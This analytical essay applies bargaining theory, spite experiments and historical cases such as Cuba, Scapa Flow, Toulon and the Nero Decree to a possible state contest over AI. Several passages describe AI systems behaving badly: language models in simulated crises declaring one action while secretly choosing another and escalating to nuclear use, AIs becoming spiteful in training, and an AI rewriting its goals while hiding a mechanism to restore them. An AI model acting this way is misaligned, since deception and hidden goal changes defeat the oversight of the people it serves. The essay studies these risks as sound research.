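No experiment has asked people to give up anything close to what a state would lose in a war over AI. If utility is *x* − *sy*, the size of the prize doesn't affect whether a responder rejects a given split, because the responder's sacrifice and the proposer's loss grow in proportion. Levine thought this form was acceptable for the small sums in his data but "obviously" unsuitable for large stakes. Experiments with larger sums test whether people become less willing to make a rival worse off as the cost to themselves grows.

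Evidence is mixed on whether people refuse fewer low offers when more money is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) had Indonesians divide sums of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders were about as willing to refuse a given percentage as they were at low stakes. But in a Slovak experiment by Slonim and Roth, described in Karagözoğlu and Urhan's survey *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (2016), people refused 25.6% of offers below half when the sum being divided was worth 2.5 hours' wages, and 13.6% when it was worth 62.5 hours' wages. This difference appeared only as players gained experience with the game, and a government deciding whether to wreck its rival's chip factories would not have had similar practice.

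In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used a design that produced many low offers and found that the rejection rate approached zero as the stakes rose. The notes *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) report that the largest sum, in Indian villages, was about a year's income, and that only one of 24 responders turned down the offer. This is probably the best evidence that people give up ordinary spite when it becomes expensive.

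Jeon and Mago distinguish between enjoying a destructive act and enjoying the damage it does. A spiteful person's enjoyment of the act does not grow with the prize, so it would matter very little compared with a ruined economy. Enjoyment of the damage could grow as the damage does, and might still matter.

Other differences suggest that laboratory games understate the danger. Most victims were anonymous strangers, whereas rival states and companies have histories with each other. Jeon and Mago report that Indonesians who had lived through the civil conflict in Aceh destroyed more, especially when the other player belonged to a different ethnic group. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues with more than 10,000 participants, destruction also rose from about 4% to 13% when people acted in groups that hid who was responsible. It fell markedly when group members had to justify their choices to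 one another, as ministers and directors often do.

Spite should be rarer in real contests than in these experiments, because a responder who refuses an offer gives up a windfall, while a state that destroys a shared resource loses something it already depends on. The experiments suggest that few people would accept ruin purely to hurt a rival. But they are a poor guide to the few who might, and one such person could bring about that ruin if they were in charge.

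### How spite can evolve

Natural selection can favour behaviour that harms both sides when individuals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, because success then depends on how well each does relative to the others. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) analyses a population of *N* individuals in which one harms others at random. Selection favours this when the harmer's immediate loss is less than the damage divided by *N* − 1.

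This is in effect a spite weight of 1/(*N* − 1). With eleven competitors, it is worth giving up as much as 1 unit of payoff to do 10 units of damage. With two, the weight is 1, and parties who are both that spiteful can accept only an even split.

Patel and colleagues classify such harm as selfish, because the individual doing it gains from having less competition. True spite lowers the lifetime success of the one doing harm. In their model, it can evolve only if individuals direct it at those less related to them than the rest of the group, so that closer relatives benefit. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* presents a later model that includes lasting damage to the environment. In that model, even indiscriminate spite can evolve, in local groups as large as 50. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021)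 shows that harming others to one's own detriment can also emerge when individuals change whom they interact with as their behaviour evolves.

Spite can also spread because others back down from it. An animal or person known to accept heavy losses in a fight may face fewer challenges, just as the spiteful party in the bargaining model gets a larger share. Macé and colleagues think AI systems could become spiteful during training, both because of this advantage and because of scoring by relative performance.

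## Commitment, bluff and brinkmanship

A party can gain from threatening ruin if its rival believes the threat, even if the party is not spiteful and does not dread defeat more than ruin. A government that would rather lose than see everything destroyed, and so has an *L* below 0, can try to create that belief by giving up its freedom to back down or by hiding its preferences. It can also expose both sides to a danger that neither fully controls.

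Carrying out such a threat would hurt the party that made it, so a sensible rival has reason to doubt it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to overcome that doubt. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or seem irrational.

### Giving up the power to back down

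The classic example of binding oneself is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Its general might have preferred retreat to a ruinous battle, but retreat is now impossible, and an enemy who can see the bridge burning knows it.

The same trick works on the scale used for *L*. Suppose A and B both rate defeat at 0.5, so each has an *L* of −0.5. A would do worse by wrecking the resource than by accepting defeat, so B can safely take control. But if A has made the destruction automatic, B gets 0 by taking control and 0.5 by leaving it to A. B should therefore give way, although A likes destruction no more than before.

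In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and a seller each know the worst price the other would accept, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or lose the sale.

Real negotiators have to find ways to bind themselves to a position. Schelling's examples include union officials who stir up their members before wage talks. If the union wants $2 an hour and expects an offer of $1.60, its officials may persuade the members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. Management then faces a strike that the officials could not prevent. Diplomats do something similar when they make public statements that will bring charges of appeasement if they concede anything.

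A bargainer can make a threat more convincing by delegating the decision to someone with less reason to give in. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist who wants to settle a claim out of court, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next claim. An agent may also have instructions that nobody can change in time.

An automatic response removes the human decision. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. But an automated system that nobody can stop will also respond to a false alarm.

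All these devices depend on the rival knowing about them, and the rival may find a way around them. A house buyer can bet a third party a large sum that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller may be able to bring the third party into the talks and negotiate the buyer's release from the bet. Schelling also warned that a party can commit itself to demanding more than the other side can concede.

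### Choosing threats before bargaining

In 1950, Nash took the outcome of disagreement as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats matter. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the game, each player first chooses a threat, then learns the other's threat and demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. If not, they carry out their threats, so the players themselves choose the disagreement point.

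This can help a weak party a great deal. In the earlier contest where A had an 80% chance of victory, fighting was worth 48 to A and 12 to B. Dividing the remaining 40 equally gives A 68 and B 32. Now suppose B can threaten to wreck the whole prize, though it would hate to do so. Disagreement then leaves both with nothing, so they split the prize 50–50 and B gains 18.

If the parties can divide the prize freely, a threat raises the threatener's share by half the difference between the harm to its rival and the harm to itself. Here the rival would lose 48 and the threatener 12, so the threat raises the threatener's share by 18. The party with less to lose often has the better threat, whether or not it prefers mutual destruction to losing control over AI.

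When both sides can make such a threat, the threats can cancel out and leave both sides in more danger. Suppose a fight would leave each side with 30, and each can threaten an extra attack that would take 10 from itself and 30 from its rival. Making the threat adds 10 to a side's share of a deal whatever the other does, so both make it. They still get 50 each in a deal, but if the deal falls through, each ends up with −10 instead of 30.

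A player can also do worse in this game than it would have done without bargaining. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a two-player example in which the threats lead to a bargain that is worse for one player than a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

In Nash's model, players have to carry out their threats when their demands clash. Without that requirement, if talks failed, B would have to choose between a fight worth 12 and destruction worth nothing. A could guess that B would choose the fight, and B's advantage would disappear. In practice, a rival is usually unsure whether the threat is real.

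### How often a bluffer can get away with it

Suppose a rival that resists a threat gains 1 if the threat is a bluff and loses 4 if it is real, while a rival that yields gets 0. If the chance that the threat is real is *q*, resisting is worth (1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 1 − 5*q*. The rival therefore yields if it thinks the threat is at least 20% likely to be real.

If only 5% of the parties who could make the threat are genuine, the others can bluff about 21% of the time before rivals start to resist. Out of 100 such parties, 5 would make the threat sincerely and 20 of the other 95 would bluff, so one threat in five would be real.

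The more destructive a threat is, the less a rival has to believe it before yielding. If the rival would lose 99 instead of 4 when a real threat is carried out, it should yield even if the chance that the threat is real is only 1%. If 5% of parties are genuine, all the others could then bluff every time and succeed, unless rivals refused on principle to reward threats. So even if very few governments would really prefer ruin to defeat, their existence can let the rest gain by threatening ruin.

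Bluffing also makes genuine threats more dangerous. Suppose the loss is again 4, and a bluffer gains 1 when the rival yields and loses 1 when it resists. In equilibrium, bluffers make the threat 21% of the time and rivals resist half of all threats. Half of the genuine threateners then carry out their threats, so 2.5% of all encounters end in destruction. If rivals could tell genuine threats from bluffs, they would yield to the genuine threats and ignore the bluffs, so no encounter would end in destruction.

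### A small chance of a crazy leader

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models this kind of imitation in war. In the simplest version, country A can attack country B or keep the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. A rational leader of A always prefers the armistice, but a crazy one always attacks and responds to retaliation with total war. In the paper's numerical example, B's payoff is 1 from surrendering, 1.1 from an armistice and 0 from total war.

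If B knew that A's leader was rational, there would be peace. But if there is a 1% chance that the leader is crazy, a rational leader attacks about 10% of the time, and B retaliates against about 91% of attacks. War breaks out in about 10% of disputes, and more than 90% of these wars are between rational leaders.

A 1% doubt has such a large effect because B gains little by retaliating. Compared with surrendering, retaliating leaves B only 0.1 better off if A is rational and 1 worse off if A is crazy, so B is willing to surrender once one attacker in eleven is crazy. Rational leaders can therefore make ten attacks for every one by a crazy leader. If an armistice were worth 2 to B, the chance of war would drop to about 1%.

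Most of these wars are limited because rational leaders stop at an armistice. Total war occurs only when B retaliates against a leader who really is crazy, which happens in a little under 1% of disputes.

In the full model, either leader may be crazy, and B can make an offer after an attack. Each leader then has a reason to pretend to be crazy, because this may win better terms, and a reason to stand firm, because that stops the other from pretending too often. When both are very likely to be rational, these motives balance, and both sometimes pretend but neither gains from it on average. Pretending benefits a leader whose opponent already thinks they are fairly likely to be crazy, but it may not be worthwhile if the opponent is probably crazy too.

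### Waiting for the other side to give in

Some disputes, such as strikes and sanctions, do their damage gradually. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed bargaining of this kind between parties who might be obstinate. An obstinate type always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least as good and rejects all others. A rational bargainer chooses an obstinate type to imitate, and each side then waits for the other to concede. A bargainer who offered a compromise would reveal that it was rational, and could then do no better than concede.

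Jonathan Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes named after the paper, gives a simpler version. If both parties demand a share *a* and delay costs each of them a fraction *r* of the deal's value per month, each gives in at a monthly rate of

*r*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1)

Suppose both demand 60 out of 100, *r* is 10%, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. The rate is then 20% a month, and after 15 months any rational party has given in. Each rational party expects to get only 40, the same as if it had conceded on the first day, because delay uses up the extra 20 it hoped to win. In one case out of 400, both are obstinate and they never agree.

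A slightly stronger reputation for obstinacy greatly increases a party's expected share. If A has a 5% chance of being obstinate and B has a 1% chance, B gives in immediately 80% of the time, and A's expected share rises from 40 to 56. Patience also helps, but a larger demand weakens the party making it, because its rival would get little by conceding and so loses little by waiting.

The delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. Levin also describes a later model by Abreu and Pearce, in which each party has a small chance of becoming committed to the bargaining strategy it announces. As that chance shrinks, the parties end up with the division from Nash's 1953 game. Nash's result may therefore hold even when nobody can force the parties to carry out their threats.

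These models are an imperfect comparison for AI because in them a rational party can hold out for a while and then give in, having lost only time. A party that wrongly dismisses a threat to wreck a data centre as a bluff may have no later chance to give in.

### The "madman" strategy

Richard Nixon tried to exploit this kind of doubt during the Vietnam War. According to his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to stop the war, and called this his "Madman Theory". In October 1969 he ordered Giant Lance, a secret operation in which 18 B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew towards the Soviet Union, but North Vietnam did not give in.

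Strategists had argued about the madman theory before Nixon used it. Acharya and Grillo note that Schelling thought it ineffective in the nuclear age, while Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's adviser, defended it. They also quote the historian Jeffrey Kimball, who judged that it had worked for some rulers over the centuries but not for Nixon and Kissinger in Vietnam. Historical cases are weak evidence either way, since leaders who yield to a supposed madman usually have other reasons for doing so.

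A reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more credible but also makes it harder for the leader to commit to peace, especially when the reputation is very strong, according to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of research on the strategy. In the bluffing example, suppose a rival thinks a threat is 30% likely to be real, so that resisting is worth −0.5. The rival would normally yield. But if it also sees a 15% chance that the threatener will attack even if it yields, yielding is worth −0.6, so resisting is better.

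This problem should be worse in a contest over AI than it was in Vietnam, because conceding would mean giving up command of a decisive system. Few governments would willingly leave that to a leader they believed to be mad.

### The highest risk a party will run

Brinkmanship can work because a party with an *L* below 0 may still risk destruction to avoid defeat. An article on the History News Network illustrates this with two people held at the edge of a cliff. Their captor will release them when one gives in, and will give the other a prize. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump and take them both over. But if one starts dancing closer and closer to the edge, the other has to decide how much risk of an accident to accept.

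Suppose a party expects its rival to yield as long as disaster does not happen first. If the risk of disaster is *r*, standing firm is worth (1 − *r*) × win + *r* × disaster. The party does better to stand firm than to concede as long as *r* is below

(win − concede)/(win − disaster)

On the scale used here, winning is worth 1, disaster 0 and conceding −*L*, so the highest risk of disaster a party will accept is 1 + *L*.

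| Loss weight | Value of conceding | Highest risk | What the party does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | Backs down early |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | Backs down if disaster becomes more likely than not |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | Accepts anything short of certain disaster |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 150% | Never backs down |
| 2 | −2 | 300% | Never backs down |

A risk cannot exceed 100%, so a party whose figure is above that will not back down at any level of shared risk, because it prefers even certain disaster to conceding. Brinkmanship therefore works only against a rival whose *L* is 0 or less. If both sides have a positive *L* and there is no third outcome they would accept, each will keep raising the risk until disaster happens.

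The formula assumes that the rival will yield, so it can overstate the risk a party would accept. In the earlier race with even odds of winning, a party that rated defeat at 0.5 would accept only a one-in-three risk, not the 50% in the table. But doubt about the rival does not deter a party with a positive *L*, because no outcome is worse for it than conceding.

Parties can also run a far higher total risk than they would have accepted at the start. A leader who has survived one day of a crisis and expects the rival to yield tomorrow weighs only tomorrow's risk. A 5% daily risk compounds to 49% over 13 days.

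### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known case of brinkmanship is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 16 to 28 October 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered bombing the sites or invading the island, but chose a naval blockade. The blockade created situations at sea in which a war might start, and left Khrushchev to decide whether to let that risk grow.

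Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. By the formula, someone who rates winning at 1 and war at 0 will run a one-in-three risk if they rate conceding below about 0.67, and an even risk if they rate it below 0.5. Kennedy's conduct is therefore compatible with an *L* well below 0, and so is Khrushchev's, since he backed down.

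Some of the most dangerous events happened without orders from either leader. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without approval from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy held back the retaliatory strike his advisers had planned for such a case. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing until another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have known how much risk they were running, so neither could have stopped exactly at the formula's limit.

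A private trade helped end the crisis. Khrushchev publicly agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this secret.

The trade made conceding less bad for Khrushchev, which lowered the maximum risk he had reason to run. If it raised the value of conceding from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, that maximum would have fallen from 70% to 40%. Secrecy made the trade politically acceptable for Kennedy. Schelling had pointed out that a public pledge makes it harder to back down, and that parties who fear a stalemate may therefore agree to keep their dealings secret. But secrecy also left the public with the impression that firmness alone had worked.

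Fidel Castro was the leader most likely to have had a positive *L*. Near the end of the crisis he wrote to Khrushchev, urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said Castro told him in 1992 that he had given this advice knowing Cuba would be destroyed. A shared risk of war might not have moved Castro at all, but he did not command the missiles and had no part in the settlement.

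AI models have so far been less ready to step back than Kennedy and Khrushchev were. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On each turn, both players declared an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had declared. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

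Threats more often led the other model to escalate than to comply. When both sides had strong reputations for carrying out their threats, conflict came faster. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. It had seemed passive, but it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out. Because a model in a game has no country to lose, these results are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. They matter more for governments that ask such models for advice, particularly in an AI race where a rival's lead may look like a deadline.

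### Races to commit first

If the first party to bind itself wins, both have a reason to hurry. Schelling illustrated the danger with a variation on his "cross my heart" society. Suppose the buyer and seller bargain by letter, and a promise becomes binding when its writer signs it, before the other side can read it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible positions. Writers on AI call this a commitment race. It can lead to the miscoordination that Clifton described.

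Hurrying makes a collision more likely. If each party signs at a random moment within a 30-day window and letters take 3 days to arrive, the chance that the letters cross is 19%. If both rush to sign first and that window shrinks to 5 days, the chance rises to 84%.

A party that cannot receive messages has an advantage if its rival knows it cannot receive them, because news of the rival's commitment cannot stop it from making its own. Both sides may therefore try to avoid hearing from each other, which makes them even more likely to commit without knowing whether the other already has.

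AI systems might be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an AI that rewrites its own goals to make its threats credible. If two agents must agree on how to split $100, one that has made itself hate any share below 80% will probably get $80. If both have done this, they will get nothing. Others must also be able to see that the change is real, but an AI might hide a mechanism that later restores its old goals.

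Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes a more flexible way such systems might bargain. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, such as computing power or the instructions for a successor they will train together. Each eventually commits to a program that determines what it will demand and what it will do if talks fail. The program can take account of what the other's program would do. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

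Such conditional commitments give the AIs more choices than Schelling's letter writers had. An AI can also commit in stages, for instance by ruling out some programs now and leaving the final choice to a successor. It can prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to prove what it has promised.

An AI may refuse for a time to look at the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that she will follow it. If Bob expects her to see his commitments, he has a reason to commit to a high demand before she is ready. By refusing to look, she shows him that committing early would not influence her. But Bob may also refuse to look, and the two may then lock in demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource.

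DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so the danger does not come from bluffing. He does not assume that the AIs reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's choice is its best response to what the other actually does. Two AIs with no shared history may guess wrong about each other.

The models of imitation and obstinacy all assume equilibrium, and the bluffing example shows how much their results can depend on that assumption. In the example, bluffers made the threat 21% of the time because they knew that rivals would yield to a threat with a 20% chance of being real. If bluffers wrongly believe that a 10% chance is enough, they will bluff 47% of the time. Only one threat in ten is then real, so rivals who know this resist every threat, and the share of encounters that end in destruction doubles from 2.5% to 5%.

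DiGiovanni has so far offered a framework, but no predictions or estimate of how likely a collision is. He does not expect bluffing and private information to change which remedies look most promising. His example of such a remedy is safe Pareto improvements, which change a conflict in ways that leave every party at least as well off.

In a reply to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader objects that incompatible commitments need not destroy everything. Suppose Alice and Bob each commit to getting 51% of a resource, and each promises to destroy only part of the other's share if this commitment isn't met. Under the reader's rule, each punishes the other for taking too much, then adds a smaller penalty for their own shortfall. The penalties settle with each keeping 47%, so the clash destroys 6% of the resource. This could work for a stock of chips, which the parties can destroy a few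 at a time, but not for sole command of a decisive system.

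## When losing sides destroyed what they could not keep

Armies and navies have often destroyed ships, factories and oil wells to keep them from an enemy. This practice, called scorched earth, is better evidence of a positive *L* than slogans or games played for small sums, because the people who gave the orders actually faced a choice between ruin and a rival's control. There are good records of what was ordered and why in four cases from the last century.

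| Resource | Date | Who held it | Who was about to gain it | What the holders destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German fleet at Scapa Flow | 21 June 1919 | German crews under British guard | Britain and its allies | 52 of 74 ships |
| French fleet at Toulon | 27 November 1942 | The Vichy government | Germany | 77 vessels, including 3 battleships and 7 cruisers |
| German industry and transport | March and April 1945 | The Nazi government | The Allied armies | Many bridges, but far less industry than Hitler ordered |
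| Kuwaiti oil wells | January and February 1991 | The Iraqi army | Kuwait and the US-led coalition | Between 605 and 732 wells set on fire |

### Scapa Flow: a condition the British never heard

The armistice of November 1918 did not settle what would happen to Germany's surface fleet. The Allies interned the ships at Scapa Flow, a British naval base in Orkney, while they argued over who should get them. France and Italy each wanted a quarter. Britain wanted the ships destroyed, because sharing them out would have reduced its lead over other navies.

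On 18 June 1919, Rear-Admiral Ludwig von Reuter, who commanded the interned fleet, ordered his captains to sink their ships only if the enemy tried to take them without the German government's consent. If the government agreed to surrender the ships in the peace treaty, the captains were to hand them over, "to the lasting disgrace" of those responsible.

The British did not know about this condition, so it could not deter them. Reuter had good reason to keep it secret. The armistice forbade the Germans to destroy their ships, and British admirals had already approved plans to seize the fleet at the first sign of scuttling. When a rival can take away a party's means of destruction, that party may be unable to make a threat without losing the ability to carry it out.

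The timing resulted from poor information on both sides. Vice-Admiral Sydney Fremantle, who commanded the British guard, planned to seize the ships on the night of 21 June, just after the Germans were due to sign the treaty. When the Allies extended the deadline by two days, he postponed the seizure and took his squadron to sea for an exercise. Reuter gave the signal to scuttle that morning. Fremantle later claimed he had told Reuter unofficially that the armistice still held. If so, Reuter acted before the British had met his condition, though they would have met it two days later. Admiral Erich Raeder later wrote that Reuter had instructions to sink the fleet at all costs, which would make the condition little more than a formality.

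Reuter's men obeyed, partly because few unreliable sailors were left. About 20,000 sailors, many of them mutinous, had brought the ships to Britain. By mid-December fewer than 5,000 remained, and two transports took more home on the day he issued his order. The rest loosened portholes and bored holes through bulkheads in advance so the ships would flood quickly. During the sinking, panicked British guards killed nine Germans and wounded about 16.

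Germany gave up little that it could have kept by scuttling the fleet, and most of the loss fell on the French, who had hoped for a share of the ships. The British admiral Rosslyn Wemyss privately called the sinking "a real blessing" because it ended the argument over dividing the fleet. Reuter wanted to deny the ships to the enemy and cared about the navy's honour, and he asked for nothing in return. Two British admirals had recommended seizing the ships early and holding the crews ashore, which would probably have prevented the scuttling.

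### Toulon: a threat that did not deter

After France's defeat in 1940, its armistice with Germany left most of the fleet disarmed in ports under French control, and Germany promised not to seize it. Admiral François Darlan, who headed the navy, had promised Britain that no ship would fall into German hands. A promise to destroy a resource can reassure a third party as well as threaten a rival. The British were not reassured enough, and in July 1940 they attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing 1,297 people.

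The navy kept its promise two years later. When the Allies landed in French North Africa in November 1942, Germany occupied the part of France that the collaborationist Vichy government still ran. On 11 November Admiral Gabriel Auphan, the navy secretary, ordered the commanders at Toulon to keep foreign troops off the ships without bloodshed, negotiate if troops came anyway, and scuttle the ships if that failed. Germany agreed to leave the port under Vichy control, but eight days later Hitler ordered his forces to seize the fleet.

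The Germans expected the French to scuttle the fleet, and gave one of their assault groups a naval detachment to prevent it. They attacked anyway, which makes sense given what Hitler wanted. He had little use for large warships and was satisfied to see the fleet gone. The worst outcome for him was probably that the ships would join the Allies, as Darlan, who had changed sides, was urging them to do. If Hitler thought a sunken fleet was no worse than an idle one, any chance that it would defect made attacking better than waiting, even if the French were certain to scuttle it.

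A threat to destroy something protects it only from a rival that wants to use it. Threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip factories, for example, would not protect them from a rival that mainly wanted to keep their output from others.

The French admirals also had the option of sailing to North Africa and joining the Allies, rather than destroying or surrendering their ships. Crews had falsified their records to hide enough fuel for the voyage. Auphan privately urged Admiral Jean de Laborde, who commanded the main force, to join the Allies, but Laborde would not sail without a formal order from the government. An early enough order might have saved much of the fleet, but by the time the Germans entered Toulon, they had laid mines and stationed ships outside the harbour.

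Most crews carried out the order to scuttle. Sentries delayed German tanks at the gates by pretending to need paperwork. The captain of the damaged battleship *Dunkerque* refused until a fellow captain persuaded him. Some submarine crews disobeyed and escaped, and three boats reached Algeria. Twelve French people died in the operation, and the loss of the fleet left Vichy with no means of bargaining with Germany.

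The navy's preparations show that its aim was denial. Engineers at first had orders to capsize the ships, but the navy changed the plan to sinking them upright so that France could recover them after the war. Someone who mainly wanted to hurt the Germans would have had no reason to make that change. Even so, demolition charges and fires wrecked many of the ships beyond repair.

### Hitler's demolition decree

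In March 1945, with Allied armies inside Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of anything in the country that the enemy might use. He did not offer to spare any of it in exchange for Allied concessions. Germans would have suffered most, since they would have needed the bridges, power stations and food stores after the war.

*Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree) and Albert Speer's Response* contains two different reasons for Hitler's order to destroy installations. In the decree, dated 19 March, Hitler justified the order on military grounds, writing that it was a mistake to spare installations, or disable them only temporarily, in the hope of using them again after recapturing lost territory. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recorded the other reason in a letter to Hitler dated 29 March. According to the letter, Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the nation would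 be lost too, that the nation had proved the weaker one, and that the survivors would be the less valuable people.

If Speer reported this correctly, Hitler directed his spite at his own people. But almost all the evidence for the conversation comes from Speer. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes similar words, but takes them from a biography of Speer. The letter is some evidence, because Speer addressed it to Hitler, whose own words it described. It would be stronger evidence if Hitler had read it, but Speer later testified that Hitler refused to accept it.

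The decree itself gives some evidence that Hitler had a motive beyond denying resources to the Allies. Disabling a factory for a few months would have kept the Allies from using it for as long as the war was likely to last. Hitler could reject that option on military grounds only by assuming that the Allies would still be fighting long afterwards or that Germany might retake the territory.

### What Speer did, and what he said he did

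The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* records Speer's account of his resistance, which he gave in June 1946 while on trial for his life. He said he had explosives dropped down mine shafts and hidden, and had submachine guns issued to important plants so workers could defend them against demolition squads. On 29 March Hitler gave him 24 hours to declare that the war was not lost. Speer instead told Hitler he could rely on him, and Hitler gave him back control of the demolitions. Speer then issued instructions that protected industry without showing them to Hitler.

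Other evidence supports the outline of this account. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, noted in his diary that Speer had "given in", and Speer's instructions allowed local officials to disable plants and bridges without blowing them up. Some of the details are much less credible. In the same testimony, Speer described a plan to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into his bunker's ventilation, which the historian Martin Kitchen regards as an invention.

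Speer's motives are also disputed. At Nuremberg he quoted a memorandum in which he had urged Hitler to preserve the basis of life for the German people. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) examines another of his memoranda, dated 18 March, the day before the decree. In it he proposed massing every available soldier along the river lines for a last stand, hoping that a few more weeks of resistance would win the enemy's respect.

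Roy (2016), in *The Making of a Gentleman Nazi*, concludes that Speer protected industry to keep weapons production going and prolong the war, and that concern for his countrymen played no part. She draws on his confidential speeches, an official chronicle kept by a friend, and secret letters from prison. Her explanation fits the second memorandum well but fits his actions in April less well, because little weapons production was left to protect and by then Speer may have been thinking of his own future after the war.

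To someone assessing a threat of destruction, the fact that Speer wanted the factories intact matters more than his reasons. A subordinate with selfish or even warlike motives can obstruct an order to destroy as effectively as one with humane motives.

### Disobedience below the top

Others besides Speer obstructed demolitions. A University of Toronto summary of Randall Hansen's book on the subject reports that refusals to blow up bridges, wreck factories or destroy harbours increased in late 1944 and early 1945. According to HistoryNet's *Disobeying Hitler*, a review of the same book, some officials blocked orders with bureaucratic procedure instead of refusing outright, while others claimed to be complying but delayed until Allied troops arrived. Hitler's contradictory commands made this easier.

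Overy, in *Fragile Mutinies*, is more sceptical of Hansen's attempt to separate disobedience from other kinds of dissent, and suggests that the distinction may look needlessly academic in a collapsing regime. To the people who depended on a bridge, it mattered only whether someone blew it up.

Not everyone disobeyed, and disobeying was dangerous. Speer testified that Hitler had eight officers shot over a failure to destroy a bridge and announced the executions as a warning. The army kept blowing up bridges until the end of the war. Many of the same Germans who would not wreck their factories also kept fighting, and about 1.4 million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945. *Into Dust*, in the London Review of Books, cites the historian Ian Kershaw's finding that even in the last weeks, some despairing visitors left Hitler with new determination.

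Little the Allies could have offered would have persuaded Hitler to surrender. In *Why the Nazis didn't surrender*, Kershaw says that only Hitler could have negotiated an end to the war and that he repeatedly ruled it out. The Independent's *The End*, a review of Kershaw's book, describes Hitler as obsessed with the idea that heroic defeat was better than any surrender. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Kershaw rejects the view that the Allied demand for unconditional surrender was to blame, because no terms the Allies could have agreed to would have been more acceptable to the Germans before total catastrophe.

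Other Nazi leaders had their own reasons to fear defeat. Kershaw notes that they knew what they had been involved in on the eastern front and felt there was no way back. Exile or amnesty can sometimes weaken such a motive, but the Allies were very unlikely to offer these men either. Only Hitler's suicide on 30 April made surrender possible. Speer testified that when he recorded a radio speech in Hamburg on 21 April with instructions for the final phase, the broadcasting officials insisted on waiting to air it until Hitler's death released them from their oath.

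### Kuwait: a public threat and an obedient army

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and annexed it the same month, after accusing it of slant drilling into a shared oilfield and exceeding its OPEC quota. In September, Iraq's leaders threatened to destroy the region's oilfields if international sanctions strangled the country. The threat was public and conditional, but it did not get the sanctions lifted or stop the coalition from preparing for war.

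President George H. W. Bush responded with a letter to Saddam Hussein, dated 5 January 1991, warning that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Iraqi engineers began setting wells on fire that month, during the coalition's bombing campaign, and the number of fires rose sharply in late February as the ground war began.

Saddam may have had several aims in burning Kuwait's oil wells. The smoke had a military use, since it could hide Iraqi troops from aircraft. Denying fuel to the coalition is a weaker explanation, because the coalition had plenty from Saudi Arabia and did not need Kuwait's wells to win. Saddam may also have wanted revenge on a country he accused of stealing Iraqi oil. Sanctions prevented Iraq from selling its own oil, so it could not profit from the loss of a rival exporter's. By late February the fires could no longer win him any concession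 over Kuwait.

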